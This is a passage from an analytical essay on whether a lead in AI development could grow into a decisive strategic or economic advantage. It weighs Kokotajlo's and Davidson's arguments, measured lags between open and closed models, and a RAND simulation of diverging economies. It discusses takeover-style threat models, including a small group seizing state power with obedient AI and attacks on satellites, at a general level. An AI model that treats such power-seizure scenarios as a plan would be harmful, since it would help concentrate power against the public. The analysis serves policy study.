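The third row is close to the industry's recent growth. The AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A developer that hoards its innovations would need a great deal of money from investors to keep up with that. The last row represents Kokotajlo's government project, which can hoard for as long as its taxpayer funding grows as fast as its competitors do.

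Better software would also help the hoarder. If its secret methods made each chip twice as useful as the seller's, it would gain another 1.6 years in the original example. To stay ahead permanently, it would have to improve its software about 54 per cent a year faster than the seller. That would be hard for a project with a shrinking share of the world's chips, unless its own AI did much of the research.

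Selling does not guarantee growth either. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear in the industry that leading companies' profit margins will collapse if freely available models remain nearly as good as the best ones at a fraction of the cost. A seller must therefore also keep some innovations secret, because customers pay a premium only for something they cannot get more cheaply elsewhere.

The outcome depends on whether the hoarder can turn its computing power into a decisive lead before the seller catches up. Eleven months might be enough if AI research is about to speed up enormously, as Aschenbrenner expects. If the decisive capabilities are five years away, the seller catches up first, even to a hoarder that starts with four times the computing power.

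### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In January 2021 Kokotajlo published a correction, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, saying he had made a serious mistake that none of his critics had noticed. He had confused the number of ideas a leader has hoarded with its lead in clock time. A hoard of 100 ideas puts the leader a year ahead when the field finds 100 ideas a year, but only about five weeks ahead when the field finds 1,000 a year. At that faster rate, the leader would need a hoard of 1,000 ideas to stay a year ahead.

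Kokotajlo compares a race in which every project keeps all its ideas secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the follower stays three seconds behind. If most ideas are public, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader gains a little distance but loses most of its lead in time.

Suppose the leader is 100 ideas ahead when progress speeds up. Both projects now learn 900 public ideas a year, while the leader finds another 100 by itself and the follower finds 50. The lead grows by 50 ideas a year. But the follower learns 950 ideas a year, so the original 100 ideas are a lead of only five and a half weeks. At these rates, the leader would need 17 years to build a one-year lead.

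Faster progress also shortens the lead an actor needs, which was part of Kokotajlo's original argument, but the argument still fails. He estimated that a project would need to be three years ahead in a world moving ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution, and he assumed that a project with a three-year lead today could keep it as progress accelerated. He now thinks this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

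Kokotajlo thinks that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably still gain a DSA. He also expects leaks to speed up less than research does, which would make a DSA more likely than it was in the past. But he no longer thinks that an ordinary lead tends to grow into a decisive one. According to Lawfare, *AI 2040*, a recent policy roadmap that he wrote with many co-authors, envisages the United States and China being very open with each other about AI research so that neither feels it has to race.

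Data from the research group Epoch AI illustrate his correction. Its capabilities index combines many tests into one score. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. A lead of 8 points equals 16 months of progress at the slower rate and about 7 months at the faster one.

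### Leads as measured in late 2026

One way to measure how long an AI lead lasts is to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

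These lags grow every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Earlier open models had similar lags at release: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. The lags show no clear trend, even though the field moved much faster in 2026 than in 2024. Followers seem to have accelerated along with the leaders, as in Kokotajlo's example of the two cars.

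Other measurements give somewhat different results. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index, in the first five months of 2026. Their organisation's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. But at the long-run rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months.

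Part of the difference may come from the way companies release models. Scores rise in jumps, so an open model's score rarely matches an earlier closed model's exactly, and the measured lag depends on which neighbouring model the researcher picks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 recommends fitting smooth lines to both groups and comparing those. The lag also depends on the choice of test. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, Willison reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that another index placed it ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi cost half as much to use as Opus 5.5, which shows why the closed companies worry about their margins.

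China's lag behind the United States has been longer on average. Every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and others in 2025, places rivals 3 to 9 months behind the leading company, which fits these measurements fairly well.

The lag seems to be longer for some dangerous skills. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American test of cyberattack ability in July 2026, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a longer lag for this skill than Edwards and Emberson had found for general ability. The British AI Security Institute's *Kimi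 K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the October model performed about as well on three simulated networks as a closed model from June. The institute thinks the gap has broadly held since July, when it was 4 to 7 months. A state that wants a military lead should care more about these results than about general scores, but its lead in cyberattack ability is still well under a year.

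All these studies measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, whereas a clock-time lead depends on how fast the follower moves from here. The two are equal only if the follower closes the gap as fast as the leader covered the same ground. If the leading laboratory is the first where AI does most of the research, a rival could take much longer to match its next few months of progress than it took to match the last few.

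### Why leads erode

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Abiri argues against governments dropping safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri criticises the "durable lead assumption", the belief that a burst of speed can produce a lasting advantage. People who expect leads to last usually point to the cost of data centres, controls on chip exports and the difficulty of switching suppliers. Abiri replies that the American lead has shrunk despite these advantages and America's much greater computing power.

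The main evidence comes from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, although an exam cannot show much of a gap once both models answer nearly everything correctly. The next edition of the index put the overall gap at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), so the lead has not shrunk steadily.

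Abiri argues that followers catch up partly because repeating an achievement soon becomes much cheaper. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (pieces of text) between November 2022 and October 2024. These savings make it easier to reach the leader's old position, but the leader can also use them to move further ahead. Cheaper training therefore limits how long a capability stays exclusive but does not necessarily close the gap.

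Knowledge also spreads through publications, leaks and people. Developers openly released about two-thirds of the new foundation models of 2023. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March of that year, and people quickly built many derivatives of it. An intruder also stole details of OpenAI's internal work. Abiri adds that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Researchers who change employers take their experience with them, even if their contracts stop them from taking documents.

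A rival can learn from a stronger closed model without stealing its weights by sending it many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This is called distillation, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of it in early 2025. Selling access to an AI model reveals more than selling access to a search engine, because the model's answers are good training material. A seller can block suspicious accounts, but it cannot easily distinguish a rival's questions from those of a customer who uses the model heavily. The measured lags do not show how much Chinese companies learned through distillation and how much they would have discovered anyway.

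Moonshot, by contrast, has given its weights away. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, it had to stop accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, so it can spread far beyond Moonshot's data centres. This supports Christiano's point that a project needs other people's capital, although Moonshot earns less when someone else hosts the model.

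Abiri concludes that first movers probably won't keep their advantage for long. That seems right about the general ability of any one model, but the leaders keep releasing new models, and a follower that is always four months behind never catches up. Abiri accepts that a temporary lead could be worth having if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. Most measured gaps are shorter than a year, so anyone relying on a lead has to explain what the leader could do in a few months that a rival could not undo afterwards.

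### Models that laboratories hold back

The true gap may be larger than the measured one, because these comparisons cover only publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company uses a new model internally for four months before selling it, and a Chinese company releases its own after one month, a measured gap of three months corresponds to a real gap of six.

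A laboratory can combine secrecy with sales by delaying the release of its newest model. It earns money from its older models while using the newest one to speed up its own research, and rivals cannot distil the new model because they have no access to query it. This is probably the most realistic version of Kokotajlo's strategy, since it does not require investors to replace all the lost revenue.

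Competition limits how long a company can profitably delay releasing a new model. If an open model would match it within three months anyway, a company that waits three months has to compete with a free equivalent and can no longer charge a premium. The company loses less by waiting if its rivals depend on distilling its model, because the delay holds them back too.

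## When a lead grows into economic dominance

A country that stays four months behind the leader in AI may still keep falling further behind in income, because four months of growth adds a great deal of output when the leader's economy is growing very fast. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could come to dominate the world economy this way, without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative. In a February 2026 RAND report, Sytsma studies much the same question by running a larger model thousands of times.

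### How a fixed delay becomes a growing gap

The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's. If both grow at the same steady rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson thinks AGI could end this stability. Output would pay for more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, so growth would keep speeding up. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. For an economy that neither trades nor learns from others, he uses the equation

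$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is output at the start, $t$ is time in years and $k$ is the strength of the feedback from size to growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of $kY$ a year, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two blocs start with 60 and 40 units of output, and $k$ is 1/6000. At first, the larger bloc grows by 1 per cent a year and the smaller by 0.67 per cent.

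| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation gives infinite output in year 100, so it must break down before then, and the final imbalance depends on when it does.

The smaller bloc reaches 60 units in year 50 and stays 50 years behind throughout, a constant time lag like that between Kokotajlo's two identical cars. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares this to cyclists in the Tour de France, who spread out on a descent because a fixed gap in seconds becomes a growing gap in metres. In the central scenario of its growth model, slower adoption of AI leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would be with no lag.

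In an example closer to the present, Davidson considers a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's. If both grow by 3 per cent a year, the larger economy is 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, the same 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's. Nothing like this has happened before, but Davidson finds it plausible that both AI labour and physical infrastructure could one day double within weeks.

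### Why the leader needs half of world output

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. If two countries trade extensively, their combined size determines how fast both grow, so the largest trading bloc, rather than the largest country, pulls ahead.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Suppose it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with each other, and all countries had the same AI. With the same $k$ as before, the two blocs would start at 25 and 75 units, and by year 72 the American share would have fallen below 5 per cent. A country with under half of world output can't outgrow the rest of the world alone if the rest keeps trading, because the rest is the larger bloc and grows faster.

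A leader with less than half of world output probably couldn't bargain its way past half either. A country whose share will shrink to nothing without trade has little leverage over its partners. Davidson adds that the obvious fair deal is to split the gains so that everyone's share stays the same, and that the United States has not reached a majority in a century of trading. A leader with more than half could refuse to trade and still win, so it could insist on terms that preserve its advantage.

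The leader therefore has to produce more than half of world output first. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might make that possible, and points to Britain. Its share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900, according to a footnote in the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. An eightfold increase relative to everyone else would take the United States from a quarter of world output to about 73 per cent, and China from a fifth to two-thirds. But Britain's rise took 400 years and stopped far short of half, so it is weak evidence that any country could exceed half.

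A bloc might already have a majority. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent, but the bloc would fall below half if even Australia, at 1.5 per cent, left.

### The price of leaving

Davidson's second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. A country that stopped trading would have to rediscover what such companies know before it could make more chips itself.

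Davidson imagines a sudden decoupling that cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader that had produced more than half of total output would still do so, and would go on to outgrow the rest. It might use that prospect to negotiate a deal that spares everyone the loss. Davidson finds it especially plausible that the leader might instead decouple gradually, so that its output grows more slowly for a while but never falls.

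He thinks a government might accept a temporary loss, even one that would ruin it today, because fast growth would soon make up for it. When an economy doubles every 30 years, recovering from a fall to a third of its former output takes about 48 years. When it doubles every year, recovery takes 19 months, and when it doubles every week, 11 days.

This works only if the losses are roughly equal. If the leader's output falls from 60 units to a third of that, while the others' falls from 40 units to half, both sides end up with 20 units and the lead is gone. The decoupling model by Góes and Bekkers suggests that the Western bloc would lose less than the Eastern one, but the AI leader could also be the side that depends more on foreign factories. The argument also depends on the fast growth happening. A country that decouples in expectation of yearly doublings and gets 3 per cent growth takes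 the losses without the growth that was supposed to justify them.

### How fast the others can copy

Davidson considers diffusion the most serious objection. The leader has to discover new technologies, while everyone else can copy them, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. He says that when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, even the published graph of its performance against computing time made such systems easier to reproduce. Buyers can also take apart a robot or phone to learn how it works.

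A government that wanted to stop its country's technology from spreading abroad would have to stop its own companies from selling it. When an American company licenses a technology to a German one, both make money. But other German companies also learn from it, and nobody pays the United States for that. The sale therefore raises American output while lowering America's future share of world output, so a government would forbid it only if it cared more about the country's share than its income.

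American companies would have a strong incentive to sell AI services abroad. Davidson expects AI to provide abundant mental labour, which is most valuable when combined with factories, machines, raw materials and physical labour. Most of these are outside the United States. American AI would therefore probably direct German workers in German factories to build the first advanced robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany too. If several American AI companies competed for this business, German manufacturers might keep most of the gains. A ban on these sales would cost the American companies much of their revenue, and their customers could switch to Chinese competitors.

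He sees two main ways the effort might happen anyway. A small group might seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to control its economy. Or the United States and its allies might extend today's chip controls to AGI in order to outgrow authoritarian countries, and China and its partners could do the same if China led.

Kokotajlo, commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thought Davidson overestimated copying, and repeated his 2019 argument that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research. If AI speeds up the leader's progress a hundredfold, and a competitor needs a year to take a product apart and copy it, the copy will be a century out of date. Leaks would also become rare, because few humans would know the secrets. He argued that even a small country with a six-month lead might outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacked or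 blockaded it.

Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too. If AI makes designing a product from scratch 100 times faster, it should make copying one about 100 times faster as well. Kokotajlo agreed that this would hold if both sides had similar AI, but not if the copier's AI was six months behind in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Davidson conceded much of this. He estimated that if progress were as fast as in *AI 2027*, six months might be worth a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind, and has a similar trade-off. Diffusion determines how long catching up takes, and the leader needs speed to stay ahead.

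Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about factories. Davidson expected the explosion in software to slow down at some point, after which followers would get equally good AI. If building up robots and factories then took many years, followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the two processes to overlap, so that the leader would have more than half of the useful physical capital by the time the others' AI caught up. That would require capital to double in less than about three months, and Davidson said it was hard to know whether it would. He also doubted that a leader could simply bypass a company like ASML, which could wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought superintelligent AI would find a way to buy, hack or outmanoeuvre it.

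The leads measured in late 2026 are a few months long, which is enough for Kokotajlo's argument to hold only if both explosions happen, and happen quickly. If factories took years to multiply, such leads would give little advantage.

### Whether partners would trust each other

Davidson's last objection is that a winning bloc could itself split. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this may prefer a rule that stops anyone from outgrowing the others.

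Davidson gives four reasons why the worry that a smaller group will split off might not stop a bloc. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group could use to justify leaving. AI might help them make binding promises. If the bloc is a single country, its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. He finds the arguments from ideology and government power the most convincing.

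But his argument about government power applies only to a single country, and no country produces half of world output today. The United States would produce 49.5 per cent of the allied bloc's output, and would need only one small partner to repeat the manoeuvre against the other members. Its allies would be relying on shared ideology and promises to prevent this. European governments that have argued with Washington over tariffs may want firmer guarantees before they help build the bloc.

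Outgrowing the rest of the world also doesn't guarantee the power to dominate it. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote to Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked this. One reply in the same discussion was that such a rich country would eventually find a way to disable its rivals' weapons. That is possible, but the route to a DSA would then no longer be purely peaceful, which is what made it interesting.

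### Companies and space

A single company could decide for itself which trades to refuse, so it wouldn't need to coordinate many sellers, but it would start out small relative to the world economy. Davidson estimates the world's productive capital, such as factories and machines, at about $400 trillion. Suppose a company with a monopoly on advanced AI bought $1 trillion of capital and had nine months before rivals caught up. To exceed the world total in that time, it would need to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson expected capital to take about a year to double just after AGI, so he thought the company would probably fail.

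After discussion with readers, he still bet against the idea but thought it more plausible, because the company would have much better AI by the time the race to build factories began. His most plausible scenario starts with $250 billion, a six-month lead and monthly doublings that keep getting faster. If the doublings stayed monthly, $250 billion would grow to only $16 trillion in six months, or 4 per cent of the world's capital, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how much they accelerate.

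Growth on Earth must also stop at some point. Suppose that in the example with 60 and 40 units, neither bloc's output can exceed 600. The larger bloc reaches that limit in year 90, when it has 86 per cent of total output. The smaller one reaches it in year 140, so the larger bloc's dominance lasts a few decades.

Davidson thinks space could make economic dominance permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have resources no latecomer could match. A leader with 90 per cent of world output might take 90 per cent of the solar system's resources and keep that share even after everyone had the same technology. Davidson leaves open whether space would also help a country with 60 per cent of world output reach 90. If each country claimed resources in proportion to its economy, shares would stay the same, so the leader's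 share would grow only if being first let it claim more than that.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that being first to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would matter a great deal. In its scenario, the collectors are made from asteroids, and the first ones power the mines that supply the next. After four years, the first builder has about 80 times its original collecting area. If its initial investment was $500 million, a rival would then have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The first builder could also shade others' collectors by putting its own closer to the Sun, and might hide the project for a while as ordinary asteroid mining.

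These numbers come from the essay's unpublished modelling, and the essay's author agreed with a critic that the construction times needed better justification. The critic also doubted that serious competitors would do nothing for a year while someone else started growing exponentially. Davidson, who joined the discussion, guessed that Earth has enough room for growth for a country to gain a decisive strategic advantage without going to space.

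SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship is flying, according to a November 2026 podcast summary in Forethought's *ForeWord*. Getting to space first would not guarantee a peaceful monopoly there, because rivals might fight back. The podcast discusses how they might jam or hack satellites, aim lasers at them from the ground, or strike launch sites.

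### RAND's model

Davidson's argument depends on how quickly others copy the leader, which he can't determine. Sytsma builds a model in which he can vary the speed of copying, along with a dozen other quantities. He divides the world into two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AGI can do any work a person can. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in income, capital, technology, deployment (how widely the economy uses AI) and hardware.

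Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gap in income per head is

$$\Delta y = \alpha\,\Delta\kappa + (1-\alpha)(\Delta x + \Delta z)$$

where $\Delta\kappa$ is the gap in capital per head, $\Delta x$ the gap in technology and $\Delta z$ the gap in deployment. The weight $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3.

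Suppose the technology and deployment gaps are each 0.5 and capital is still equal. The income gap is then 0.7, so the leader's income is twice the follower's. Higher productivity also makes more investment worthwhile. Once capital has fully adjusted, the income gap is 1.0 and the leader's income is 2.7 times the follower's.

Three equations describe how the other gaps change each year:

$$\Delta\dot{x} = \phi + \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta\bar{z}$$

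$$\Delta\dot{z} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z - \tau(\Delta z - \Delta h)^+$$

$$\Delta\dot{h} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\,\Delta h$$

A dot means the rate of change, and $\Delta h$ is the hardware gap. The terms $\phi$, $\xi$ and $\psi$ give the leader its head start, which lasts from three months to two years and then fades. After that, the feedbacks decide what happens:

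- $\lambda_x$ is the effect of the technology gap on itself. A negative value means that the follower catches up by copying, and at −0.14 half the gap disappears in five years. A positive value means that better AI helps the leader build still better AI.
- $\beta$ is learning by doing. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves it. Only AI that actually runs counts, so $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps.
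- $\rho$ is the effect of quality on use, since people adopt better AI more widely.
- $\lambda_z$ and $\lambda_h$ are always negative in the simulations, because followers also catch up in deployment and hardware.
- $\tau$ is the hardware bottleneck. It slows deployment when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap and is zero otherwise.
- $\mu$ is reinvestment, by which higher income pays for more data centres and chips.

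### When the gap widens

When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close after the head start if two conditions hold:

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_x\lambda_z > \beta\rho$$

The first condition requires that the gaps tend, on balance, to shrink by themselves. The second requires this tendency to be stronger than the loop in which better AI gets used more and wider use makes it better. If the loop is stronger, any head start grows, even while rivals keep copying the technology. When $\lambda_z$ is negative, a positive $\lambda_x$ always breaks the second condition, so self-improving AI always produces divergence.

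If hardware is scarce, using AI more widely requires building more data centres first. The leader's income then becomes important, and the gap widens if

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

A chip shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect that lead if the leader's richer economy lets it keep buying more chips than its rival. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat.

He distinguishes four cases by whether hardware is scarce and whether capital adjusts quickly:

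| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Technology and deployment decide whether the gap widens | Reinvestment in hardware can widen it |
| Slow capital | The same conditions apply, but income diverges more slowly | Reinvestment can still widen it, with delays |

Slow investment gives the follower time, but it can't make a widening gap shrink when hardware is plentiful. An economy can also move between plentiful and scarce hardware, for example when growing use of AI exhausts the supply of chips.

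To show the range of possible outcomes, Sytsma sets up several archetypes, each with a six-month head start:

| Archetype | $\lambda_x$, $\lambda_z$, $\lambda_h$ | $\beta$ | $\rho$ | $\mu$ | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Near parity |
| Stable gap | −0.15, −0.15, −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | A lasting but limited lead |
| Development flywheel | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Enormous divergence |
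| Intelligence explosion | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Enormous divergence |

In the stable gap case, $\beta\rho$ is 0.08, well above the 0.0225 that catching up can offset, so the lead would grow if hardware were plentiful. Scarce hardware prevents this because $\beta\mu$ is only 0.01, below the threshold of 0.015. In the flywheel case, $\beta\mu$ is 0.09, above the threshold of 0.02, so the lead grows even when hardware is scarce.

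### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges, with each value in a range equally likely. He ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, split evenly between fast and slow capital and between head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months.

About 79 per cent of the runs had diverging dynamics. This share barely depended on the length of the head start, because that length doesn't appear in the stability conditions. The head start did affect how far the leader got. The leader became 100 times as rich as the follower in 51 per cent of runs (2,024), ranging from 39 per cent with a three-month head start and slow capital to 62 per cent with a two-year head start and fast capital. To reach that ratio from parity in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

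In the other diverging runs, 28 per cent of the total, the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer after 20 years. These runs count as DEA in the model because the gap would keep widening, but a government might hardly notice the difference from an ordinary lead.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included self-improving AI. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the other 82, and the development flywheel drove only two, because fast deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage. With self-improving AI, the median time to reach that gap was about 10 years, and some runs took only three, as Sytsma reports in his shorter account. Without it, the median was about 14.5 years.

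The 51 per cent figure depends on the range chosen for $\lambda_x$, so it is not an estimate of the chance of dominance. The range is −0.30 to 0.50, which means that about five in eight runs assume self-improving technology. Roughly 78 per cent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of the rest. If only a quarter of the runs assumed self-improving technology, and these rates stayed the same, the overall share would fall from 51 to about 24 per cent.

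The upper limit of that range rests on a series of guesses. Sytsma supposes that only the leader automates AI research, that half of the resulting software progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after others have copied what they can. He then holds the value fixed for 20 years, so it would not fall even if a follower automated its own research six months later, as the measured lags suggest it might. He had no evidence on learning by doing or the effect of quality on use, so he let each vary from 0 to 1.

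The model is useful mainly for showing which conditions matter. It gives good reason to think that reinvestment could sustain a lead even if rivals can copy the technology, but in the simulations reinvestment seldom produced extreme dominance within 20 years.

### What the follower can do

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop a run that was heading for a hundredfold gap. In the main test, the follower acts when the leader is five times as rich. One policy, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows both its research and its use of AI. The other, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

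| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided with self-improving AI | Avoided without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

In runs with self-improving AI, even strong denial usually only delayed the hundredfold gap, by 1.3 years on average. It rarely made $\lambda_x$ negative, so the gap remained self-reinforcing. Strong denial worked more often when it began while the gap was still small, preventing a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of these runs.

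Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength, but this fits the runs with self-improving AI better than the others. Without self-improvement, strong denial worked almost as well late as early, and moving from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap tripled the success rate. The group has only about 80 runs, so each run changes the success rate by more than a percentage point.

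It is hard to say what full-stack denial would look like in practice. The model requires the poorer side to cut off the richer side's supplies, but in today's best-known example, the chip controls, the leader restricts the follower. China could try this with rare earths, but a follower without a similarly scarce resource might have no such option. The model also assumes that the follower loses nothing by trying.

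### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that AGI does what its operators want. It leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control, so no run ends with a leader losing everything to its own systems. Its results can therefore inform estimates of $p$, the chance of gaining a decisive lead, but not of $R$, the added risk.

The model also leaves out most deliberate policy. Apart from the two packages in the table, governments don't react to what they see, so the follower can't find allies or gradually devote more of its income to catching up as the danger grows. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, a gap that grows without limit in the model might instead level off at a very large size. The model also assumes that AGI can replace people in any job. In a version where human work remains important, extra AI adds less to output, so differences in its use lead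 to smaller differences in income.

Sytsma's model has no explicit trade between the blocs beyond flows of capital, which makes its results hard to compare with Davidson's condition that the leader must produce half of world output. Sytsma's hundredfold gap is in income per head. A leader with 1 per cent of the world's people would need almost exactly this gap to produce half of world output, while a leader with 4 per cent, roughly America's share, would produce about 80 per cent. A country with less than 1 per cent of the world's people could therefore reach the hundredfold gap and still produce less than half of world output.

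Sytsma observes that if the leader exported goods made with advanced AI, both sides might gain, and the follower might have less reason to develop its own advanced AI. The income gap between them could then widen even as the follower grew richer every year.

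## What winning is worth in a world that could trade

A country can fall behind in AI and still grow richer every year, so the gap between it and the leader overstates what it loses by not leading. The break-even formula uses three values: $W$ for the world in which the actor has won, $T$ for the world in which it invests and trades, and $L$ for the world in which it has tried to win and failed. The world behind $T$ is the easiest to picture because it looks most like the present.

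### What a country gets without the lead

Most of the value of a new technology goes to the people who use it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices. At that rate, AI that created $1 trillion of value would bring its developers about $22 billion in extra profit. A hospital in Brazil or a factory in Poland could share in the rest even if its country had no leading model.

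Innovators kept so little partly because competitors soon copied them. The holder of a decisive lead would have no such competitors and could probably keep much more. Nordhaus's estimate is therefore good evidence that $T$ is high while the market stays competitive, but it provides little evidence about $W$.

A follower can also gain by specialising, even if the leader is better at everything. Suppose that in a day the leader can produce either ten units of AI services or five machines, while the follower can produce either one unit or two machines. To make a machine, the leader gives up two units of services and the follower only half a unit. If they trade machines for services one for one, the follower can make two machines in a day and exchange them for two units of services, twice what it could have produced itself. The leader gives up one unit of services for each machine instead of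 two.

How much a country gains from AI also depends on its labour market, public finances, banks and willingness to change, according to CFR, the American foreign-policy institute. It concludes that the United States and China will not necessarily gain most just because they build the best models.

The United States and China may not be competing for the same prize. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, forecast an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in different parts of the industry. In January 2026, when he wrote, American companies controlled about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. Kahl expected this to keep the United States ahead in the most advanced AI services, but he thought China might do better at spreading slightly weaker, cheaper models around the world and at putting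 AI into factories, vehicles and other machines.

If Kahl is right, $p$ is low, because an advantage in one of these areas does not automatically carry over to the others. $T$ is also fairly high for both countries, since each makes something the other would like to buy. Kahl saw such a division as a danger for the United States, which could lose foreign markets to Chinese suppliers. Third countries might welcome it, because having two suppliers would let them bargain.

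### What a leader could take beyond that

CNAS examines the geopolitical effects of AGI by asking how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence. Even the country with the best AI could lose influence, for instance if its customers come to see it as a threat. The most obvious ways to gain power are to charge more, threaten to stop selling, use force, and claim resources that nobody owns yet.

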